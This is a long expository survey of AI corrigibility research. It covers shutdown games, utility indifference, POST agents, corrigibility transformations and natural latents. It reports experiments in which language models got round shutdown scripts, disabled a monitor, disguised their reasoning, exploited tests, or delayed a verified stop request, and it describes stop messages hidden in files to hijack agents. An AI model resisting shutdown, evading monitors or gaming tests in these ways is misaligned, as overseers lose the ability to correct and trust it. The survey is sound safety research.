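Other defenders of the approach point out that the paperclip AI never considered that people might want something other than paperclips. If it had given the truth some probability, enough evidence would have convinced it, and it would then have resisted shutdown only when shutdown really was a mistake. This is correct, but MIRI wanted corrigibility to protect against mistakes in an AI's goal, including mistakes in the rule for learning that goal. Building an AI that is safe only if its designers got the rule right solves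 a restricted problem, which assumes that much of value specification has already succeeded. The approach might still be a useful stopgap if AI systems remain uncertain for a long time and models of human error improve quickly enough.

### Mistakes in the learning rule

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculated the possible effects of such a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general theory behind the off-switch game, an AI helps a person whose goals it has to infer. In Carey's first example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50.

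A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. It is uncertain about what the human wants, but learning the truth gives it even more reason to go ahead. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages 2.5 per game over all games, and gains at most 2 in any of the others, so the game is not worth playing.

Adding a shutdown button helps only if the AI is hard-coded to obey it, because the faulty AI otherwise ignores it. With an obedient AI, the human can recommend the safe action and press the button if the AI does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this protection fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works. Offering a large reward for shutting down doesn't work either, because even an AI without the error would then switch itself off and do nothing useful. Together, Carey's examples violate each of MIRI's first four conditions.

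Testing the AI first may not reveal the fault. Carey considered an AI that obeys for a trial period, then acts on its own if it predicted the human's instructions accurately. Suppose its model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always asks for the good one, so the AI's predictions all seem correct, and when the trial ends it starts doing the bad one.

Carey, whose research MIRI supported, chose the numbers to make a point, so they don't indicate how common such errors would be. But the example shows that the off-switch theorem relies on the AI having a correct model. One could object that a programming error can ruin any safety method. Carey accepted that some part of the system has to work, but wanted that part to be a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify. The module could override everything else, and the AI would have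 no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but did not provide one.

### Keeping the human in control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, changed the requirement. They described how the AI must behave and what must follow, because anyone can test this without knowing how the AI works inside. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user into continuing the conversation, or open a new window when the user tries to close the old one. They called an AI "shutdown instructable" if it satisfies three conditions:

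- **Obedience.** If the human asks for shutdown, the AI shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The AI ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down does no harm on average, so the AI cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Such an AI does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient AI stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The AI therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down does no harm.

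The definition keeps much of MIRI's informal list. To guarantee shutdown, an AI has to keep its button working and make sure its subagents obey commands. The ban on manipulation is weaker. Carey and Everitt admitted that their AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human would not stop it. Safety also depends on the user as well as the AI, so an AI that is safe with an attentive person may be unsafe with a careless one.

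CIRL aims for an AI that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. An AI might achieve this by manipulating its user, working out what the user really wants, and doing the opposite of what the manipulated user tells it. But Carey and Everitt proved that an AI that meets this goal must keep its user vigilant and obey shutdown requests if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, does not always shut down, and remains uncertain about whether the human would prefer it to stop. So uncertainty can make an AI obedient, but the proof applies only if the uncertainty lasts.

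Obedience has a further advantage when people change their minds. Carey and Everitt proved that an AI serves its user at least as well as shutting down would, whatever the user comes to want, if and only if it is obedient and ensures that the user is vigilant. They had to assume that the change of mind does not make the user less vigilant.

None of the earlier methods Carey and Everitt examined met their definition without strong assumptions. They proposed an algorithm that does, by requiring the AI to satisfy the three conditions while it pursues its task. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human, so the algorithm needs the human's utility function. They acknowledged that anyone who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. They hoped that approximations would be good enough, such as AI advisers that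 debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for large and irreversible effects.

### Making deference a goal

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, no longer tried to derive deference from uncertainty, and made it a goal in its own right. The AI receives five scores, in order of priority:

1. deference, which is +1 if it waits for permission and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off;
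2. keeping the off switch working;
3. truthfulness, which is +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, a penalty for changing how easily a range of other goals could be achieved;
5. usefulness at its task.

The AI multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of usefulness can make up for disobedience. Suppose usefulness runs from −1 to 1, the impact penalty is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An AI that waits for permission but lies, has a high impact and fails at its task scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An AI that acts without permission scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher.

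Nayebi proved that in a single round the best policy for such an AI meets four of MIRI's five conditions exactly. The proof interprets them in its own way:

| MIRI's condition | What the AI does in Nayebi's proof | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when asked | Always waits for the human's answer | The rules of the game carry out a shutdown order, so the AI never has to obey one itself |
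| Do not prevent the request | Never disables the switch | It may influence the answer by choosing which truths to tell |
| Do not cause the request | Never switches itself off or lies | The same |
| Pass these properties to successors | Not covered in a single round | Left to the version with many rounds |
| Otherwise pursue the goal | Chooses the true message that serves its task best | It has to ask before it acts |

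The AI can choose which truths to tell, and this is a serious gap. In the last step of the proof, the AI chooses its message based on how the human is likely to respond. For example, a medical AI could say that a drug works for 90% of patients and leave out a dangerous side effect. The impact penalty might rule this out, depending on which goals the designers include in it, but the AI still has the kind of incentive that MIRI wanted to remove.

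A corrigible AI can also do harm if its overseer is careless. In one of Nayebi's examples, the overseer approves every request, although each action is worth −2 and shutdown would be worth −1. To show that the AI benefits people, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt defined them.

A real AI would have to learn the five scores. Nayebi proved an upper bound on the chance of failure that is proportional to a combination of two errors: how far the learned total can be from the intended one, and how far the AI falls short of the best policy. With the weights above, if both errors are at most 0.01, the chance of failure in a single round is at most about 12%. Nayebi's summary describes the first error as an average, but the theorem requires it to be small in every possible situation.

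### Many rounds and new agents

The extension to many rounds brings back the problem the weights were supposed to solve, because the reward for deference gives the AI a reason to stay switched on. An AI that plans ahead values a score *t* rounds from now at γ^*t* times its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose it expects the human to switch it off in this round if it waits. Counting only deference, waiting earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. If it disables the switch and acts, it loses 1 now but can earn 1 by waiting in every later round, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) over a long game. With γ = 0.9, disobedience is worth −1 + 9 = 8, compared with 1 for waiting.

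Nayebi's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the safety margins between the weights to be larger than anything the AI could gain later. Nayebi says suitable weights exist for values of γ up to one third at best, but the true limit is lower. The margin that protects the low-impact score can be no larger than that score's weight, *w*. The other safety scores have larger weights, so the margin must exceed a possible later gain of more than 8*w* · γ/(1 − γ). It can do so only if γ is less than one ninth. Even at that limit, a score two rounds ahead counts for little more than 1% of its full value.

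Nayebi suggests capping the rewards of an AI that looks further ahead. But if the same cap applies in every round, it also limits the penalty for disobeying now, so it does not help when the discount factor γ is one half or more.

Errors in learning also matter much more over many rounds. The bound on the chance of failure contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ = 0.1, this exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the guarantee is useful only if the errors are tiny. The theorem therefore covers AI that hardly plans ahead, whereas MIRI was worried about AI that does.

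Nayebi satisfies MIRI's condition on successors by stipulation, defining the action of creating a new agent so that the new agent inherits the five values exactly. The proof does not show that the AI would choose to build corrigible agents if it could build others, nor does it address how an AI could trust a successor that reasons differently.

Nayebi recognises that an attacker might overwrite an agent's values, and proves that no program can decide for every altered agent whether it will ever misbehave. Like the other undecidability results, this does not rule out a proof about a particular design. Nayebi instead proposes simulating an agent for a limited number of steps, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter.

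Nayebi sees the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning task of collecting enough data and generalising from it. The truthfulness score, for example, could come from checking a language model's statements against reliable texts. This improves on Carey and Everitt's algorithm, because developers can try to measure deference or truthfulness without first working out everything people value. But Nayebi's theorem assumes that the learned scores stay accurate in every situation, even after a sharp left turn, and that the AI comes close to maximising them.

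## Do unusual preferences or rewritten goals solve the shutdown problem?

Nayebi's AI defers because it gives deference more weight than anything else it could achieve. Other researchers leave the AI's normal goal alone and change only how it values being shut down. The oldest such proposal is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong put forward in 2010 and MIRI examined in its 2015 paper on corrigibility. The designers add a correction to the AI's utility function so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much as continuing to run.

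Suppose a factory robot expects to make goods worth 10 if it keeps running and nothing if someone shuts it down. The correction then pays it 10 for shutting down. If there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button, the robot expects

0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · (0 + 10) = 10.

It would also expect 10 if it disabled the button or pressed the button itself, so it has no reason to do either. This meets MIRI's second and third conditions.

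Now suppose the wire to the button is fraying, and mending it would take time the robot could spend making goods worth 1. If the robot mends the wire, it expects 9 whether it keeps running or shuts down, because it would make goods worth 9 by running and the correction would give it 9 for shutting down. If it lets the wire break, it expects 10. The robot therefore leaves the wire alone, and soon nobody can shut it down.

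*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the failures that MIRI reported. An indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. An indifferent robot might start a chemical process that becomes dangerous when left unattended, because the process is safe as long as the robot keeps running. It also has no reason to use resources to give the robots it builds shutdown buttons, which MIRI's fourth condition requires.

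Thornley and colleagues also find drawbacks in several related ideas. Designers could make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible, but it might discover the truth, or the false belief might lead to other false beliefs that make it less capable. They could give it the goal of being shut down and make shutdown the reward for useful work, but it might misbehave to make people switch it off. They could also limit its goal to a fixed period, but perhaps no period is both long enough for the work and short enough to be safe.

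### Why ordinary preferences lead to trouble

The philosopher Elliott Thornley investigated how general the difficulty is. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he kept four of MIRI's five conditions and dropped the one about building other agents. His version of the problem is weaker than MIRI's, and it also leaves out repairing the button.

Thornley considered an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent its being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one. If it values running on at 10 and being shut down at 4, its options are worth

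- 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 4 = 7 if it leaves the button alone;
- 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 4 = 9.4 if it tries to prevent a press;
- 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 4 = 4.6 if it tries to cause one.

It will try to prevent a press. If it valued shutdown more than running on, it would try to cause one.

The theorem does not require the agent to put numbers on outcomes. It assumes that the agent

- ranks two options the same way whatever else is on offer;
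- has transitive preferences, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- prefers a higher chance of the better outcome;
- does not mind how probability is divided between outcomes it values equally;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Any such agent that prefers running on to being shut down, or the reverse, will interfere with the button.

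A useful agent will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent that discovers facts might find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Thornley showed that if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either ranks two options or regards them as exactly equal, at most 6 of the 36 pairs can be ties. In the rest, the agent has a reason to influence when it is shut down.

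Patience makes the shutdown problem worse. Suppose the agent would rather find 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow than 6 today and 2 tomorrow. If it likes 6 today and 2 tomorrow at least as much as 6 today followed by shutdown, it will give up a fact today to prevent the shutdown. If it instead prefers 6 today followed by shutdown, a similar argument shows that in some cases it will give something up to cause a shutdown.

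These results narrow the search, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the assumptions. Utility indifference violates the first, because the correction depends on which options are available. Training an agent to dislike tampering would violate the last, but Thornley doubted that developers could make the dislike general and strong enough. The agent would have to learn, for example, that avoiding shutdown by manipulating its user is tampering but avoiding it by satisfying its user is not. Thornley chose to give up completeness instead.

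### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposed training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's life until shutdown. A POST agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses between them at random.

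People have such gaps in their preferences too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent this, because pistachio would have to have the same utility as both mints, whose utilities differ.

Incomplete preferences could threaten reflective stability. Someone who prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, ending up worse off. An agent that foresaw such losses might rewrite itself to have complete preferences. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it, in this case by refusing the second swap. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way,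 but designers only need an agent that can do it.

Thornley says a POST agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a real agent never chooses between two definite lifespans. Whatever it does, there is some chance that it will be shut down early and some chance that it will be shut down late. He also assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds, just as someone happy to let a wheel pick their ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias it. It follows that the agent is neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to change how likely each lifespan is.

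His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each lifespan, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in each case, and allows it. It defers even though its goal is wrong, whereas the robot in the off-switch game deferred because it wanted what was best for the human.

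This reasoning is often a mistake. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You will wish you hadn't paid whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, but paying makes a smashed one much less likely. Thornley replies that you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the $10 and have a smashed one. The POST agent has no comparable preference for a longer life, so by its own standards it loses nothing by reasoning this way.

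The argument works only if resisting shutdown would set back the agent's goal. If the quickest way to make paperclips happens to cut the cable to the shutdown button, a neutral agent will cut it. It also won't repair a fraying cable, because the repair would mean fewer paperclips and would change only the chance of shutdown. MIRI found the same fault in utility indifference. A neutral agent does at least care how well its goal is met if it is shut down early, so it has a reason to avoid plans that would do badly in that case.

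### Training for neutrality

Thornley and colleagues tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent moves onto a button that delays shutdown, and the most valuable coin is worth going for only in the longer run. To make agents vary the length of their runs, Thornley and colleagues multiplied the reward for each coin by

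0.9^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

where *i* is the number of the current run in a series, *N* is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and *k* is the number of lengths available. If both of the first two runs were long, another long run multiplies the reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time it has.

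After about 131,000 runs, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the delay button almost every time, while the other agents pressed it about half the time. On a measure of randomness where 1 is an even split, the ordinary agents scored 0.20 and the others scored 0.99. The ordinary agents collected 94% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, and the others collected 90%.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and four language models. They found that the order of the answers had partly produced their first language-model results, so they repeated the experiments in October 2026. The training questions asked a model to choose when it would be shut down and how well it would do a task. In the main test, it could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. For example, a model writing a legal brief had a 65% chance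 of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It could change these chances to 25% and 75% by spending time on a script, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model would not write it. A second test used cases in which paying brought only a small gain. The models paid in the following percentages of their answers:

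| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, POST training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The training carried over to a kind of choice the models had not practised. Added randomness does not explain the change; for example, the trained models still declined to pay at least 92% of the time when paying also lowered the expected score. But a neutral model would never pay, and all four paid in at least about two thirds of their answers on the main test. The models were also answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the test does not show what they would do to avoid a real one.

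In the online discussion of the paper, a defender of POST conceded that it does not guarantee anything about the agents that a POST agent builds. An exact copy of a POST agent would also be neutral, and a POST agent would not give up anything to hide what it was building, so people might notice in time. These are reasons for optimism about MIRI's fourth condition, but they are not enough to meet it.

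### Rewriting the goal

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and constructs a version of it that accepts changes, including shutdown, which Hudson treats as one kind of update. The construction works as follows:

1. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, so every action comes in two forms, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how much the original goal would gain if it took that action and refused updates.
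3. It receives this prediction as its reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting.
4. It cares only about the reward for its current action, which it receives before the action takes effect.

Suppose a robot can go straight to a target, passing a point where it may receive a shutdown signal, or first make a detour to disable the signal. Under its original goal, going straight is worth 10 if the robot refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 9. After the transformation, going straight is worth 10 if it refuses and 10.1 if it accepts, while the detour is worth at most 9.1. The robot therefore goes straight to the target and stops if told to. Disabling the signal gains it nothing, because it could refuse shutdown without the detour. It also has no reason to trigger the signal, because being shut down does not earn the 0.1 bonus.

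Hudson claims that this construction meets four of MIRI's five conditions, all but the one about new agents, and proves that until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on its original goal as before. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, and that an action's results don't depend on the goal of the agent taking it.

An extension to cover successors lets the agent refuse updates to any successor it creates, so that a corrigible one is no worse for its goal than an incorrigible one. The agent also receives a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating a successor that would be incorrigible or would build incorrigible agents. This goes further than Nayebi's proposal by giving the agent a reason to choose corrigible successors. But the extension solves a restricted problem, because Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that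 create bad successors. Drawing up that list would require knowing how a more capable system will behave, which is much of what MIRI was trying to find out.

The transformed agent, like the others, plans as if nobody will stop it. It has no reason to repair a broken shutdown channel unless its original goal gives it one. Hudson also acknowledges that the agent might block shutdown as a side effect of its other actions, and that designers must attach at least a small penalty to blocking the channel.

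Hudson objects that Thornley's proposal can reduce performance, and that a POST agent treats surviving a shutdown command as certain even when the chance is tiny. Such an agent might therefore keep preparing for a future it will almost certainly not have.

In Hudson's grid experiments, standard training methods almost never produced the intended response to shutdown signals, but the transformation usually did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the instructions mentioned that they could, and 1% of the time when the instructions described the transformed goal instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about nine tasks in ten, so accepting correction did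 not make them behave well otherwise. The experiment changed only the instructions, and it is still unknown whether training can give an AI the transformed goal or whether the AI would keep it in unfamiliar situations.

### Would a narrower requirement be enough?

David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many arguments for existential risk from AI, thinks these proposals address too broad a problem. Thorstad is concerned with the claim that people could not stop an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. So the AI needs to shut down on request, and not prevent requests, only when its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since it would be helpful for an AI to encourage people to stop it before a catastrophe.

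Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem does not show this narrower problem to be hard, because the agent's preferences may change when someone makes a request. His dog prefers to eat what it finds in the street, but prefers to drop it when told to. A request also gives the agent information. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 from continuing to run and 4 from shutting down. If a request to stop convinces it that continuing has a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000, the expected value of continuing falls to 0.95 · 10 − 0.05 · 1,000 = −40.5, and the agent will shut down.

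This works only if a disaster for people is also a disaster by the agent's standards. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the request that people object, but it might still expect to make more paperclips by carrying on. Thorstad accepts that such an agent would resist. But he thinks an AI that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop, and that anyone who expects the second kind has to argue for it.

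Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved that in some unfamiliar situations, most of the goals consistent with an AI's training would lead it to avoid shutdown. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any of those goals. Thorstad replies that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either. That seems right about present systems, but such lessons would stop carrying over in a sharp left turn.

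Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 1 in a short run or, by delaying shutdown, one worth 100 in a long run. An ordinary agent collects 100. A POST agent chooses the length at random and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with other agents that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley can reply that an agent in the real world would not choose the length at random, because each of its options would carry some chance of each length. But it would still refuse to give anything up for a longer run, even when its users would want it to.

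Defenders of the wider requirement have a good reply to Thorstad's redefinition. Training an AI to accept shutdown only before catastrophes requires some way of recognising them, and people will often want to stop a system because they don't know what it is about to do. An AI that judged the danger for itself might judge wrongly for the same reasons that made it dangerous. Thorstad's solution also relies on the AI caring enough about human welfare or wishes, so it would not protect people from an AI with the wrong goal.

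Whether AI will care enough depends on what training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, but also presents Christiano's opposing view that training which rewards deference would make deference stable. It reports that no result yet decides between them. Thorstad is right that the theorems alone do not settle the question, but his criticism does not show that the problem is easy.

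The proposals compare with MIRI's requirements as follows. The last row comes from MIRI's informal list rather than its five conditions for shutdown.

| MIRI's requirement | Utility indifference | Nayebi, single round | POST | Corrigibility transformation | Catastrophes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when asked | Yes, while the button works | Yes, but the rules of the game enforce it | Yes, if resisting has a cost | Yes, for requests through approved channels | Only before a catastrophe |
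| No incentive to prevent the request | Met | Never disables the switch, but may influence the answer | Met if preventing it has a cost | Met if preventing it has a cost | Only before a catastrophe |
| No incentive to cause the request | Met | Never lies or switches itself off, but may influence the answer | Met if causing it has a cost | Met if causing it has a cost | Dropped |
| Builds only agents that obey shutdown | Not met | Not covered | Not guaranteed | Met if bad successors are recognisable | Dropped |
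| Otherwise pursues its goal | Yes, as if shutdown were impossible | Yes, but asks first | Yes, but will not pay to keep running | Yes, until an update | Kept |
| Keeps the button working | Only if its normal goal says so | Yes | Only if its normal goal says so | Only if its normal goal says so | Left out |

### What current models do

Developers can also ask their models to allow shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a script would shut them down when they asked for the next one. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading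 models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, have since tested models on a wider range of tasks and shutdown requests in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, 0.8% to 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

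Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish their work. Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its work. When told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it decided to hurry.

Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate of resistance rose from zero to 23% on one set of tasks, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. But obeying every request isn't safe either, since anyone could then stop an agent by hiding a message in a file. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 such messages in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Fable 5 for only one. Giving models a reliable way to check who is asking avoids much of this conflict without changing their preferences.

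Good results on this test do not show that a model meets MIRI's conditions. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an AI that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals the test gave them, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do to pursue a harmful goal acquired in training. Some may also have recognised the test, since other AI systems that judged the transcripts mostly found the two benchmark sets easy to identify as evaluations, though they were less sure about recordings of real developers' work.

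The formal question may still matter less than MIRI thought. Thornley's theorem and MIRI's conditions concern agents whose actions follow from consistent preferences about outcomes. If a model stops because it was trained to follow its operator's instructions, and it keeps following them as it becomes more capable, developers could use that obedience to correct its other faults without first finding a utility function that guarantees it. They would need evidence that the model obeys in situations where it could prevent the request and has a goal of its own to protect. Biyani and colleagues propose experiments with each of these features, including tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

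## Do natural abstractions and latent-knowledge research solve the ontology problem?

The shutdown proposals limit the damage an AI can do with the wrong goal, but they do not make its goal refer to the right things. Doing so is the ontology problem. MIRI illustrated it with a diamond maximiser, which has to identify diamond in its own model of the world and identify it again when the model changes.

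De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined and might not appear at all. This is an ontological crisis because the agent's goal has no clear meaning in its new, better model of the room.

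Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, as AIXI does, since the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this for much the same reason that Soares and Fallenstein later gave: the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. He wanted to carry the goal across instead. If *U* is the goal in the old model, and φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that state *s* of the new model corresponds to state *t* of the old one, the goal in the new model is

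U′(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) · U(*t*)

He looked for a φ that lets the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would by using the new model directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

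His test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand in the old second square, it would assign a value of 1 to the new second square and about a half to the middle one.

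De Blanc called this method ad hoc and said it was impractical for large ontologies. It also starts from a model that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas a modern AI learns its model. MIRI's problem therefore involves three tasks. The designers have to find diamond among the concepts the AI has learned. They, or the AI itself, have to keep track of that concept when the model changes. The AI also has to pursue diamond rather than something that only correlated with it in training. De Blanc's corridor example illustrates the second task, with the first and third already done.

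### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth's research on natural abstractions deals with finding concepts and keeping track of them. A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Two models can make the same predictions with completely different latents, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine stressed. Yet babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out most of the likely meanings. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another.

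Their answer has two conditions. Take two portions of gas in a closed container, some distance apart.

- **Mediation.** Given the latent, the two parts are independent. Once you know the temperature of the gas, the molecules in one portion tell you nothing more about those in the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the latent. You can measure the temperature in whichever portion you like.

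A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the gas. They divide it into the same two portions and make the same predictions about them, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

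If Alice can read the temperature off either portion, then both portions carry that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the portions have in common, so it must contain the temperature too, perhaps mixed with other things. For the converse, Bob may use the complete state of the first portion as his latent. This satisfies mediation because someone who knows everything about the first portion can't learn more about it from the second. Alice's latent must then follow from the first portion alone. Bob could equally have chosen the second portion, so Alice's latent must also follow from the second alone.

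Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measured the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since it makes the two batches independent. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because the batches will agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Their theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the majority:

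ε(mediation) + 2 · ε(redundancy) = 0 + 2 · 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Neither quantity is quite a natural latent. Knowing only that heads came up more often than tails leaves the batches dependent, since a coin that gave 900 heads in one batch will probably give about 900 in the next. The exact bias fails because a batch of 1,000 tosses lets you estimate it only to within about 0.03. A natural latent has to be more detailed than which side came up more often but less precise than the exact bias. The bias rounded to a few values is one example, though even that will meet both conditions only approximately.

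In MIRI's problem, Alice could be the AI's old model, which represents carbon atoms, and Bob the new one, which represents protons, neutrons and electrons. If diamond is a natural latent over, for example, two halves of a crystal, and the models make the same predictions about both halves, then the new model must contain enough information to work out whether the crystal is diamond, even though nothing in it is labelled "diamond". This is real progress on keeping track of a concept, because the theorem guarantees that a good translation exists under these conditions, whereas De Blanc's search might not find one.

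### What the guarantee assumes

The requirement that both models make the same predictions is the most restrictive, because an AI usually adopts new physics when it predicts better. The models may disagree about other things, but they have to agree about the two parts in question. Near-agreement is not always enough, because a small difference in predictions can come with a vastly larger difference in concepts. Wentworth and Lorell had already found a counterexample. Suppose one model treats two million-bit strings as random and unrelated, while another treats them as identical, apart from a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated. In the first model, a latent containing no information is natural, since the strings have nothing in common. In the second, the natural latent is the entire million-bit string, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. Yet someone who relied on the second model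 when the first was right would lose only about 50 bits of predictive accuracy in total.

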